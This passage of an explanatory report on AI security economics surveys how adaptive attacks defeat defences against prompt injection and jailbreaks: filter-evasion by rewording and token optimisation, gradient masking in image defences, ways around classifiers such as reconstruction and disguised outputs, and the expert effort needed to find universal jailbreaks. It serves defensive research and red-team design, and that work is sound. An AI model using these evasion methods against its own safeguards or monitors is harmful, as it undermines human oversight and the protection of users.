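A falling number of reports may also mean that fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of the effort behind the reports. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes at the browser maker Mozilla changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so counts of this kind partly reflect the amount of work people put in.

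Rediscovery is a more direct test of whether the stock of flaws is small, because two people searching a small stock should often find the same flaw. When an earlier version of Rescorla's paper circulated, Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) agreed that the question was open. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) studied rediscovery directly and also reported depletion in OpenBSD, but Ozment's later work with Schechter found that depletion began later and went more slowly than he had first estimated. A 2017 RAND Corporation report supported Rescorla's view that attackers have seldom found the flaw a defender has just discovered, though it did not settle the matter.

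For mature software, then, the stock of weaknesses does seem to shrink, but over years. That would be too slow to help much if a developer replaces a language model every few months, since each new model may bring new weaknesses.

### When both sides search harder

Automated search lets attackers and defenders do more at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked which side gains when both increase their effort. Let N be the number of flaws, and let A and D be the numbers that the attacker and defender would each expect to find before running out. The expected number that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

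min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N.

In Anderson's example, a system has a million bugs, of which the attacker finds 1 a year and the defender finds 10,000. After a year, the attacker has an average of 0.99 bugs that the defender hasn't found. If both sides search 50 times as hard, the attacker has 25. If they search 100 times as hard, the defender finds every bug and the attacker has none. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that extra effort on both sides first helps the attacker, who finds gaps in the defender's coverage, and later helps the defender, who fills them.

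The turning point comes later if bugs get harder to find as fewer remain. Under Anderson's assumption that every bug has the same constant chance of discovery, Paddy's stock of bugs peaks at about 37 when both sides search 100 times as hard, and falls back to one only when they search about 650 times as hard. A defender could therefore spend a long time in the range where better tools leave it worse off.

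The formula also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that overlap helps the defender, and suggest that the flaws found by highly optimised tools may overlap more than those found by people. In the extreme case, both sides run the same tool and find flaws in the same order, so whoever searches more is always ahead. That would favour a large AI company over most attackers, if it used the same tools as they do.

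Two further assumptions are more of a problem for learned systems. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result depends on a fixed system having a finite number of flaws, but developers keep changing their models. The defender wins in the long run only by finding flaws faster than new ones appear. The formula also assumes that every flaw the defender finds is fixed. If one patch in ten failed to stop a close variant, Paddy would still have ten usable bugs after Brian had found all million. More searching would not remove them unless Brian also patched better.

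Before AI tools improved, a shortage of skilled attackers may have mattered more than the number of flaws. In a 2019 column in the computing magazine ;login:, Geer repeats Dave Aitel's argument that flaws are plentiful but people who can turn them into working attacks are scarce. For the sake of argument, Geer assumes that attackers use only one flaw in 200. Irregular warns that AI could end this scarcity by sharply reducing the resources needed for the most demanding steps of an attack. In the queue model, a would then rise even if the number of flaws stayed the same.

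### Hosted models and downloadable models

In an article published by the Belfer Center, Slayton argues against describing all of cyberspace as favouring attack. She thinks the balance between attack and defence makes sense only for particular operations between particular adversaries. For AI models, the balance depends heavily on who runs the copy under attack.

A company that hosts its model can watch attempts as they happen, including failed ones, and use what it sees to close accounts and prepare a patch. Suppose a jailbreak attempt works one time in 1,000, and the company detects one in 100 failed attempts and closes the account each time. The attacker has about a 9 per cent chance of succeeding before losing an account, and so needs about 11 accounts for each success. Without monitoring, the attacker could make the 1,000 or so attempts required from a single account.

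Attackers can reduce this advantage by doing most of their searching on another model. An attacker who arrives with a prompt that works one time in ten has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding before losing the account. Attackers can also open new accounts. Stricter monitoring would close more innocent users' accounts.

The company hosting a model can also patch every copy at once, as soon as it has a patch ready. Makers of ordinary software depend on customers to install updates, and Rescorla noted that substantial numbers of machines remain vulnerable months after a flaw becomes public. The host can also withdraw a risky feature from everyone while it works on a patch.

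The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, loses all of these advantages for copies already downloaded. Attackers can search unseen on their own computers, make as many attempts as they can afford, and use the model's gradients to guide the search. They may not need to search at all, because they can retrain their copy to remove its safeguards. The developer can release a safer version but can't make anyone use it. If attackers find four weaknesses a month in the old version, it will have 48 known weaknesses after a year, and the developer can't fix any of them in the copies already downloaded.

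How much this matters depends on the kind of attack. The person running the model has good reason to install a safer version when the threat is prompt injection, because they are the victim, but in a jailbreak they are the attacker and will keep the old one. Open weights also help outside researchers find weaknesses, as source code does for ordinary software. Their discoveries can improve the next version and protect people who update, but attackers will still have the old copies.

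### Can anyone count a learned system's weaknesses?

These calculations need the number of weaknesses, or at least the rate of discovery, and both are hard to define for a learned system. According to a question-and-answer post from Microsoft, nobody can strictly count all the unknown bugs even in ordinary software, because some belong to types that nobody has thought of yet.

Testers can estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap between two independent searches, as ecologists do when they count fish in a lake. If one team finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m flaws appear in both sets, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. For example, if the teams find 40 and 50 flaws with 10 in common, the estimate is 200. The estimate is too low if both teams find mainly the easy flaws.

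With a language model, the estimate depends on which attacks count as the same. Suppose two teams each collect 50 successful jailbreak prompts. If only identical wording counts as a match, they may have none in common, and the formula gives no finite total. If they sort the same prompts into broad types, such as role-play, both teams may have found the same five types, and the formula gives a total of five.

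One remedy is to count two attacks as one weakness if a single patch stops both. The count then reflects how many patches the developer has to make, but it depends on the type of patch. A filter might stop two prompts that retraining would have to deal with separately.

Testers can avoid counting weaknesses by measuring how much work each new attack takes, as some now do for language models. If the work hardly changes as the developer keeps patching, weaknesses are effectively dense. If the work per attack doubles whenever the developer's total effort doubles, patching gives the steady return in Anderson's K/t formula. If it rises much faster, the developer may be running out of weaknesses to fix, or the testers may have run out of ideas that a different attacker would still have.

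## Why do defences that passed their tests fail later?

Many developers evaluate a new defence with a static test, which uses a fixed list of attacks collected beforehand. A determined attacker will use an adaptive attack, designed or optimised against that particular defence. A defence can therefore pass a static test and still fail against an adaptive attack.

### A filter that blocks every known attack

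Suppose the developer of an assistant that summarises web pages adds a filter against prompt injections like the hidden instruction to recommend a bakery. The developer collects 200 pages with hidden instructions and trains the filter to give every page a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The assistant won't read any page that scores 5 or more. All 200 pages score at least 7, so the attack success rate in this static test is 0 per cent.

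An attacker with a copy of the system wants a page that scores below 5 and still makes the assistant recommend the bakery. The attacker asks a language model to reword the hidden instruction, measures the new page's score and whether the assistant still recommends the bakery, keeps the best version and repeats.

| Version of the instruction | Filter's score | Chance that the assistant obeys if it reads the page | Chance that the attack works |
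|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 80% | 0% |
| Best after 10 rewordings | 6 | 70% | 0% |
| Best after 30 rewordings | 4 | 60% | 60% |

The final wording is less persuasive than the original, but it gets past the filter. Seeing the filter's score helped the attacker a great deal, because after 10 rewordings the attack had still never worked, and only the falling score showed that the search was making progress.

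In a static test the attacks are chosen before the defence, but in real use the defence comes first. This order would matter even without any rewording. Suppose there are three possible attacks and three possible filters, and each filter stops a different two of the attacks. If the attacker chooses first, the developer can always pick a filter that stops the chosen attack. If the developer chooses first, the attacker can always pick the one attack that the filter misses.

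Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, did to real detectors what the bakery's promoter does in the example. They added a string of tokens to each malicious instruction and searched for strings that minimised

αL_attack + (1 − α)L_detect,

where L_attack is low when the agent carries out the instruction, L_detect is low when the detector calls the text harmless, and α sets the balance between them. (If the two models split text into different tokens, the search alternated between the two goals.) One detector, a small model trained to recognise prompt injections, flagged 61 per cent of the original instructions. It flagged only 1 per cent of the optimised versions aimed at one agent and 10 per cent of those aimed at another.

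### Broken image defences, 2017 to 2020

Researchers working on image classifiers had encountered this problem years earlier. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner took ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and evaded all of them, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts.

Athalye and colleagues, whose 2018 paper warned about hidden gradients, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Each defence's developers claimed it worked even against an attacker who knew everything about the model. Seven relied on hiding the gradient. Some cleaned up each picture before classifying it, using an operation with no useful gradient. To attack these, Athalye and colleagues ran the real cleaning step to compute the classifier's answer, but computed the gradient as if the step left the picture unchanged. A cleaned picture looks much like the original,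 so this gradient was accurate enough to guide the attack.

The attacks broke six of the seven defences completely, reducing their accuracy under attack to 9 per cent or less, and broke the other partly. Adversarial training, which doesn't hide the gradient, held up better. One version kept 47 per cent accuracy on a standard set of small photographs.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a developer's own test attack isn't working. An attacker who can change a picture without limit should always succeed, so a lower success rate points to a fault in the attack. Another sign is that random guessing finds errors where gradient search finds none.

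Developers responded by testing more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of image defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then picked thirteen recent defences and got past all of them.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences with well-known tools, using simpler attacks than the ones the developers had tried. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had set the search to maximise a quantity that didn't track success, so even a perfect search could have failed. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing. They chose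 the defences to illustrate different ideas, so their results don't show what share of all defences would fail. But they reported every defence they had initially selected, including any that proved hard to break.

### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers moved on to language models, many went back to static tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, judged that testing had become worse than it was for images a decade earlier. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences of four types:

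- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a passage that its developers optimised to block known jailbreaks.
- **Training.** The developers of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign trained models on examples of attacks.
- **Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate models that screen text for attacks.
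- **Secret checks.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and raises an alarm if the text distracts it. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions again, the instructions probably came from the text it was reading.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose whichever of four kinds of search seemed most promising: gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, or human attackers. The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts at each target, and the evolutionary search could send up to 800 queries.

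Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded on 98 per cent of harmful requests against RPO and on all of them against Circuit Breakers. They beat StruQ in every case tested. Against Data Sentinel, they made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with more than 80 per cent accuracy, about the same as with no defence. MetaSecAlign had let through 2 per cent of a fixed set of attacks, but an evolutionary search beat it in 96 per cent of scenarios.

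The next table shows the other seven defences, each protecting an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard prompt injection that comes with the benchmark. The median includes only successful searches.

| Defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of evolutionary search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
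| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard resisted best, but with it the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. The results also varied by model. On GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, the search succeeded in 47 to 81 per cent of scenarios, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these figures, but did not test this.

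The study also left out defences that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text. Injected instructions cannot change such a plan, so the attack could not have succeeded in most of the study's scenarios. These defences suit fewer tasks, but because the study didn't test them, it doesn't show that every kind of defence fails.

Nasr and colleagues tested human attacks through an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, and together they beat every challenge. In 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, the search succeeded in 69 per cent and the participants together succeeded in all of them. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two scored below the search. Much of the human advantage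 may therefore have come from hundreds of people making independent attempts, while the search ran only once per scenario.

The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defence. Most human submissions failed. In one challenge, competitors faced GPT-5 with and without the Protect AI filter, and the published success rates both round to 0.0 per cent. In another, adding PromptGuard to Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to raise the success rate from 9 to 24 per cent. The filter probably did not make the agent easier to attack. Prizes went to the shortest working prompt, so people who had found one kept submitting variations, and these count as further successes.

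### How much does adapting add?

Zhan and colleagues isolated the effect of adapting an attack to a defence. They tested eight defences against prompt injection on an agent that ran on Vicuna 7B, and six of them on another that ran on Llama 3 8B, both small models with open weights. Without a defence, plain attacks succeeded in 56 per cent of 100 test cases on the Vicuna agent and 9 per cent on the Llama agent. The strongest defence cut the success rate on the Vicuna agent to 12 per cent. Adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half of the cases against every defence on both agents.

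One of the defences paraphrases incoming text to break up strings that an attacker has optimised. On the Llama agent, strings optimised with no defence in place got past the paraphrasing 8 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for strings optimised with the paraphrasing in place. The agent and the attacker's goal were the same in both cases, so a test that only reuses strings optimised without the defence can greatly underestimate how often attacks will succeed.

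Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested stronger models with far fewer attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender in 21 scenarios, such as trying to get a password out of an assistant. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could learn from every reply, but the defender started each round afresh with no memory of the last. Attacks succeeded in the first round in 0 to 1 per cent of contests. By the fifteenth round, they had succeeded in 7.9 per cent of contests against Opus, 9.5 per cent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 per cent against Gemini. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range, 8.3 to 19.0 per cent.)

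The increase alone doesn't prove that the attackers learned. An attack with an independent 1 per cent chance in each round would succeed within 15 rounds 14 per cent of the time, which is close to the result for Gemini. But Jain and colleagues ran a control experiment on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts who couldn't see the earlier ones won none.

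### Are these attackers realistic?

An attacker does not need unlimited attempts to break these defences. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, but half of their successful searches against an agent protected by PIGuard took no more than 46 queries, and most of the other defences in the table were broken in fewer. To stop these attacks by limiting attempts, an operator would have to notice the attacker within a few dozen tries.

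The objection is stronger when it concerns what an attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the filters' confidence scores, and Zhan and colleagues used the parameters of every model and the exact wording of the defence's prompts. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page may never find out what an agent did with it, so they need somewhere to practise, such as their own account with the same product.

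Keeping a defence secret seems to help only a little when the attacker can practise. On an agent that ran on Llama 3.3 70B, the search got past the MELON defence 76 per cent of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95 per cent with full knowledge. For images, *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested whether nine defences that fail against a fully informed attacker still work against attackers who cannot see inside the model.

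A defence that only makes attacks harder might also be worthwhile. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching each raised the median number of queries from 13 to 14, which is hardly an obstacle. PIGuard raised it to 46 and stopped some attacks altogether, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with it. An agent that always refused a randomly chosen 47 per cent of tasks would complete about as many as the agent with PIGuard did, and attackers could reach it through only the other 53 per cent, whereas the search beat PIGuard in 71 per cent of scenarios. This comparison is rough, because Nasr and colleagues measured ordinary performance on a wider set of tasks than they attacked. They also did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break. Even a few dozen attempts might deter an attacker who risks exposure each time, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated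 attackers.

Some developers would reply that they never meant their defence to be used alone. Nasr and colleagues tested MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection, both alone and behind filters, so their results allow a partial test of this argument.

| Protection for Llama 3.3 70B | Success of evolutionary search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|
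| None | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign training | 96% | 37 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 45 |
| Both | 64% | 93 |

Adding the training to the filter about doubled the number of queries but didn't lower the success rate. Even in theory, this pair offered little benefit, because the success rate would still have been about 59 per cent if the two layers had failed independently. Combining defences can also make a model less robust. Tramèr and colleagues found that many image defences combined with adversarial training left a model less robust than adversarial training alone did.

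The reply is still reasonable for complete products. Zhan and colleagues attacked defences one at a time and acknowledge that combinations could be stronger. None of these experiments included account bans or a person who approves risky actions. But a developer who presents a defence as one layer should test it inside the full system, against attacks on that whole system, and report how much protection the layer adds.

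### Why progress is harder to measure than with images

Researchers who attack image classifiers can agree on a limit, such as changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, then run the best automated attack and count the classifier's mistakes. Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreak research has no equivalent test, because free text has no natural limit for comparing defences and automated search for jailbreaks is unreliable.

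Scoring is also unreliable. Some language models that researchers use as judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless. An attack that gets past the target's safeguards may also get past the judge, so researchers record a successful attack as a failed one. In the extreme case, a developer could build the same judge into the defence and block every reply it flags as harmful. The defence would then get a perfect score even if the judge missed harmful replies.

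Measuring how much a defence degrades normal performance is also harder for a chat assistant than for an image classifier. A classifier has one task, so the drop in its ordinary accuracy captures most of the loss. A chat assistant has so many uses that a defence could damage some that nobody thought to test. Commercial developers also often patch their systems without announcing it, so two teams may test different systems under the same name.

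Tests of prompt injection avoid some of these problems, because a tester can check whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. But automatic scoring can still go wrong. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ with reinforcement learning, their attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. The team checked successful attacks by hand for this reason.

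Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue scientific progress through narrower problems with exact rules, since those who can't solve these have little hope of solving vaguer ones. They are responding to the view that the field looks stuck only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They agree that demonstrating an attack on a real product can be valuable even when nobody can define the harm precisely.

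### Why fixed benchmarks go out of date

A published list of attacks becomes less informative once developers can train against it. It can also become too easy a test without such training. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so a developer could have added a useless filter to that model and reported an attack success rate of zero. The evolutionary search succeeded against the same model in 75 per cent of scenarios.

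Attacks found on one model may also be a poor test of another. Jain and colleagues saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The replays succeeded 67 per cent of the time against the original model but only 12 per cent against the others. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Testing a model with attacks collected from an easier target can therefore make it look almost invulnerable.

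Testers can still reuse old attacks to check that an update hasn't undone a patch, but they need to generate new attacks against the current version to estimate how it would fare against a new attacker.

### Designing a red-team exercise

These problems affect how red-teamers, who attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses, should plan and report their work. A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, the success rate was still rising at the fifteenth round, so more attempts would probably have produced a higher figure. Reporting the rate after different numbers of attempts would let readers choose the figure that matches the attacker they are worried about.

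Testers should also report what information each side keeps between rounds. In three scenarios, attacks succeeded in 57 per cent of contests when the defender had no memory of earlier rounds, and in 31 per cent when it could remember them. An attacker can often wipe the defender's memory by opening a new chat, so the lower figure applies only if the operator can prevent that or link the chats together.

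Averages can hide serious weaknesses. Opus and GPT-5.4 had similar overall results, but in the scenario with the secret password, attackers beat Opus in 30 of 60 further contests and GPT-5.4 in only 6. Gemini lost only 3 of these, but it lost 26 of 60 contests in which the attacker invoked a false authority, while Opus lost none. Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph telling the defenders to trust the original task over later additions. This cut successful attacks in the false-authority scenario from 13 of 45 to none, but left the password scenario unchanged at 18 of 45. An overall score would show only a moderate improvement, even though the password weakness was as bad as before.

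More attackers find more weaknesses. The three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. But they also had three times as many contests, so the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than from differences between the models. AI attackers sometimes refuse to attack, which is one reason to include people. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling these people exactly which defences they face.

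Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argued that much red-teaming lacked this kind of planning. They studied six exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and early versions of Claude, and found that most had broad aims such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour. The developers hoped vague instructions would encourage variety, but some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Harder attacks may therefore have gone untried. They concluded that offering red-teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them safer.

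Their evidence came from public documents, and companies may do better work in private. They accept that red-teaming can be useful and propose questions for organisers to answer in advance, such as which version of the system to test, what threat model applies and how much risk is acceptable. Some later work meets much of this standard. For example, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how a Microsoft team tested more than 100 products, using an explicit scheme of threat models and attacking whole systems. But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises most exercises for looking only for technical flaws in models. Organisers can also fail to define the harm and then look for it only in the model's replies, which combines both faults.

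### When to publish an attack, and what prizes buy

Feffer and colleagues found no common standard for disclosing results. The organisers of three of the six exercises published specific examples of harmful behaviour, and one of them released all 38,961 attacks. Others withheld theirs because the findings were too sensitive.

Rescorla argued that publishing a software flaw does more good than harm only if attackers are likely to find it anyway. That condition seems to hold for most of the methods in these studies. Tramèr and colleagues used familiar tools, and Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their evolutionary search produced. Keeping such methods secret would hinder developers who want to test a defence, while a determined attacker could probably work the methods out.

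A working prompt against a named product gives attackers something they can use at once and teaches other researchers relatively little. If the company hosts the model, the finder can report the prompt privately and allow time for a patch before publishing. Tramèr and colleagues similarly contacted the developers of academic defences before publishing their attacks, and offered to share code or examples. All but one group replied and confirmed that the attacks worked.

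Published attacks help later attackers. The automated attack in *IterInject* (2026) starts from 27 strategies that other researchers had extracted from public red-teaming submissions. Developers can train and test their defences on the same strategies, but they benefit only if they do so before attackers reach their product.

A bounty or prize fund attracts attempted attacks from people the developer would never have hired. The competition run by Nasr and colleagues paid $500 in prizes per challenge and produced hundreds of working attacks. Most participants won little or nothing, so that figure understates the labour involved and doesn't show what an attack would cost someone who had to pay for every hour.

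A competition's rules also influence which attacks people find. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, and competitors could take the prize by finding a shorter one. This rewarded people for refining attacks that already worked. A company that wants to find different kinds of weakness could pay more for the first example of each kind, but someone would have to decide when two attacks are the same kind.

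## Are the best-defended language models becoming harder to break?

Adaptive attackers have beaten so many published defences that counting their successes can't show whether defences are improving. The effort behind each success is more informative. Testers usually measure how long it takes, or how much it costs, to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a category such as biological weapons.

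Universal jailbreaks matter more than single lucky prompts because serious misuse takes many steps, and an attacker with a universal jailbreak has to search only once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needed a separate trick for each exchange, and each trick worked 95 per cent of the time, a run of 100 exchanges would succeed only 0.6 per cent of the time.

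### Hours of expert work

In May 2024, leading models were easy to jailbreak. The UK government's AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, tried simple attacks on four widely used chat models. All four gave harmful answers 90 to 100 per cent of the time when testers made the same attack five times in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

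The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers tried to make each one answer requests for help with misusing biology. An expert broke the first system in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

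The comparison covers only two unnamed systems, and the time to a first success depends partly on luck. Biological misuse is also among the most heavily defended categories, perhaps because blocking it interferes with relatively few legitimate uses. The institute often found jailbreaks much more easily for other requests, and basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The 40-fold rise therefore shows what determined developers achieved in one category, and the typical model may have improved far less.

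General ability explains little of the difference in how well models resist attacks. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The UK AI Security Institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences. A more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

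In 2026 the institute also tested OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks. It found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks spread over many exchanges, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. The institute said the work took six hours. It then tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, even as OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to its findings.

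| System | Kind of request | Expert effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| First system in the 2025 report | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Second system, released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyberattacks | Often a few hours, with extra access |

The last two rows concern a different kind of request, so they don't continue the trend in the first two. They suggest that in 2026 an expert could still defeat some of the strongest cyber safeguards in about a working day. We would need an earlier cyber test under the same conditions to tell whether that effort is rising.

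### How Anthropic's classifiers work

The institute links the progress in biology partly to extra layers of protection around the model. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the most thoroughly documented of these. A safety classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules about what its assistant may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemicals on the most restricted list. Anthropic then trains the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from these rules, so the training can cover a whole subject, not only the attacks already recorded.

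The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, who introduced the method, described thousands of hours of red-teaming. A bounty programme for breaking the system produced one universal jailbreak. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7 per cent and made the assistant refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests.

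Further testing found two kinds of attack that still worked. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material and asks the model to reassemble them. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer. For example, a book club member might ask the assistant to discuss the suspects in a detective novel as if they were vegetables. A classifier that checks only the answer would classify a remark about carrots as harmless.

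Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the request and the answer together, so it can see that the carrots stand for suspects. This cut successful attacks by more than half in tests with human red-teamers, but increased computing costs by 50 per cent. To save money, Anthropic put a cheaper check in front of it. If the first check costs c₁ per exchange and passes a share q of exchanges to a second check costing c₂, the average cost is

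c₁ + q·c₂.

If the second check added 50 per cent to the computation needed for an exchange, but the first check sent it only 2 per cent of exchanges, the second check would add 1 per cent on average. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computation but doesn't make the assistant refuse a harmless request, so Anthropic can set the first stage to flag anything slightly suspicious.

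The weakness of this design is that an attack that gets past the first check never reaches the second. If the first check catches 98 per cent of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95 per cent of those, together they catch 93 per cent. The second check alone would catch 95 per cent if it performed equally well on all exchanges. The first check therefore has to use little compute and still miss very few harmful exchanges.

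Anthropic uses a linear probe for this. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them, much like the score in the program that sorted cats from dogs. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Ball and colleagues identified a problem with filters that compute less than the model they protect. The probe avoids some of this problem because it uses the main model's own processing.

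Anthropic argues that attackers find it harder to manipulate a model's internal numbers than its answers. That is plausible for customers of a hosted model, who can't see those numbers. But an attacker with the model's parameters could include the probe's score in a gradient search, as Zhan and colleagues did with prompt injection detectors.

Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to break the new system, and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. In a month of ordinary use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1 per cent to the computation needed to run another model, Claude Opus 4.

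These are the company's own tests. The hours are a better measure of effort than the number of attempts, because the red-teamers averaged about two attempts a minute and many were probably automated or quick variations on one another. Still, 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak is a strong result. It suggests a developer can make a classifier both cheaper to run and more robust, although the published summary leaves out how the time was divided between testers and how much of the safeguards they could see.

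### What a jailbreak costs

The results from Anthropic and the UK institute come from different attackers working under different conditions, so it is hard to compare one company's models with another's. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, ran the same attacks on models from four companies. The team works with FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and includes Pelrine and Gleave, who also worked on the Go attacks.

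The researchers broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 were basic ways to present a harmful request, such as putting it in a story. Another 21 were additions, such as a false claim of authority, and 17 were transformations, such as turning text into a picture. The last six were fixed follow-up messages. The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. The researchers generated 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more.

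Timm and colleagues tested the attacks on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in one of these areas, then on at least half of 24 others. They then tried the attacks that passed on the full set of 72 requests for that area, and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of them.

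| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok, 77 per cent of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3 per cent of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46 and 1.8 per cent. The two kinds of attack tended to succeed against the same models on the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.93. A low-effort random test can therefore show where a vulnerable model is weak, but it badly underestimates how easily a skilled person could break it.

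The costs in the table are the total spent on the random attacks divided by the number of jailbreaks found. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding a single jailbreak for a particular subject, taking into account that many of the successful attacks were near-copies. For every subject except biology, the estimate was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini.

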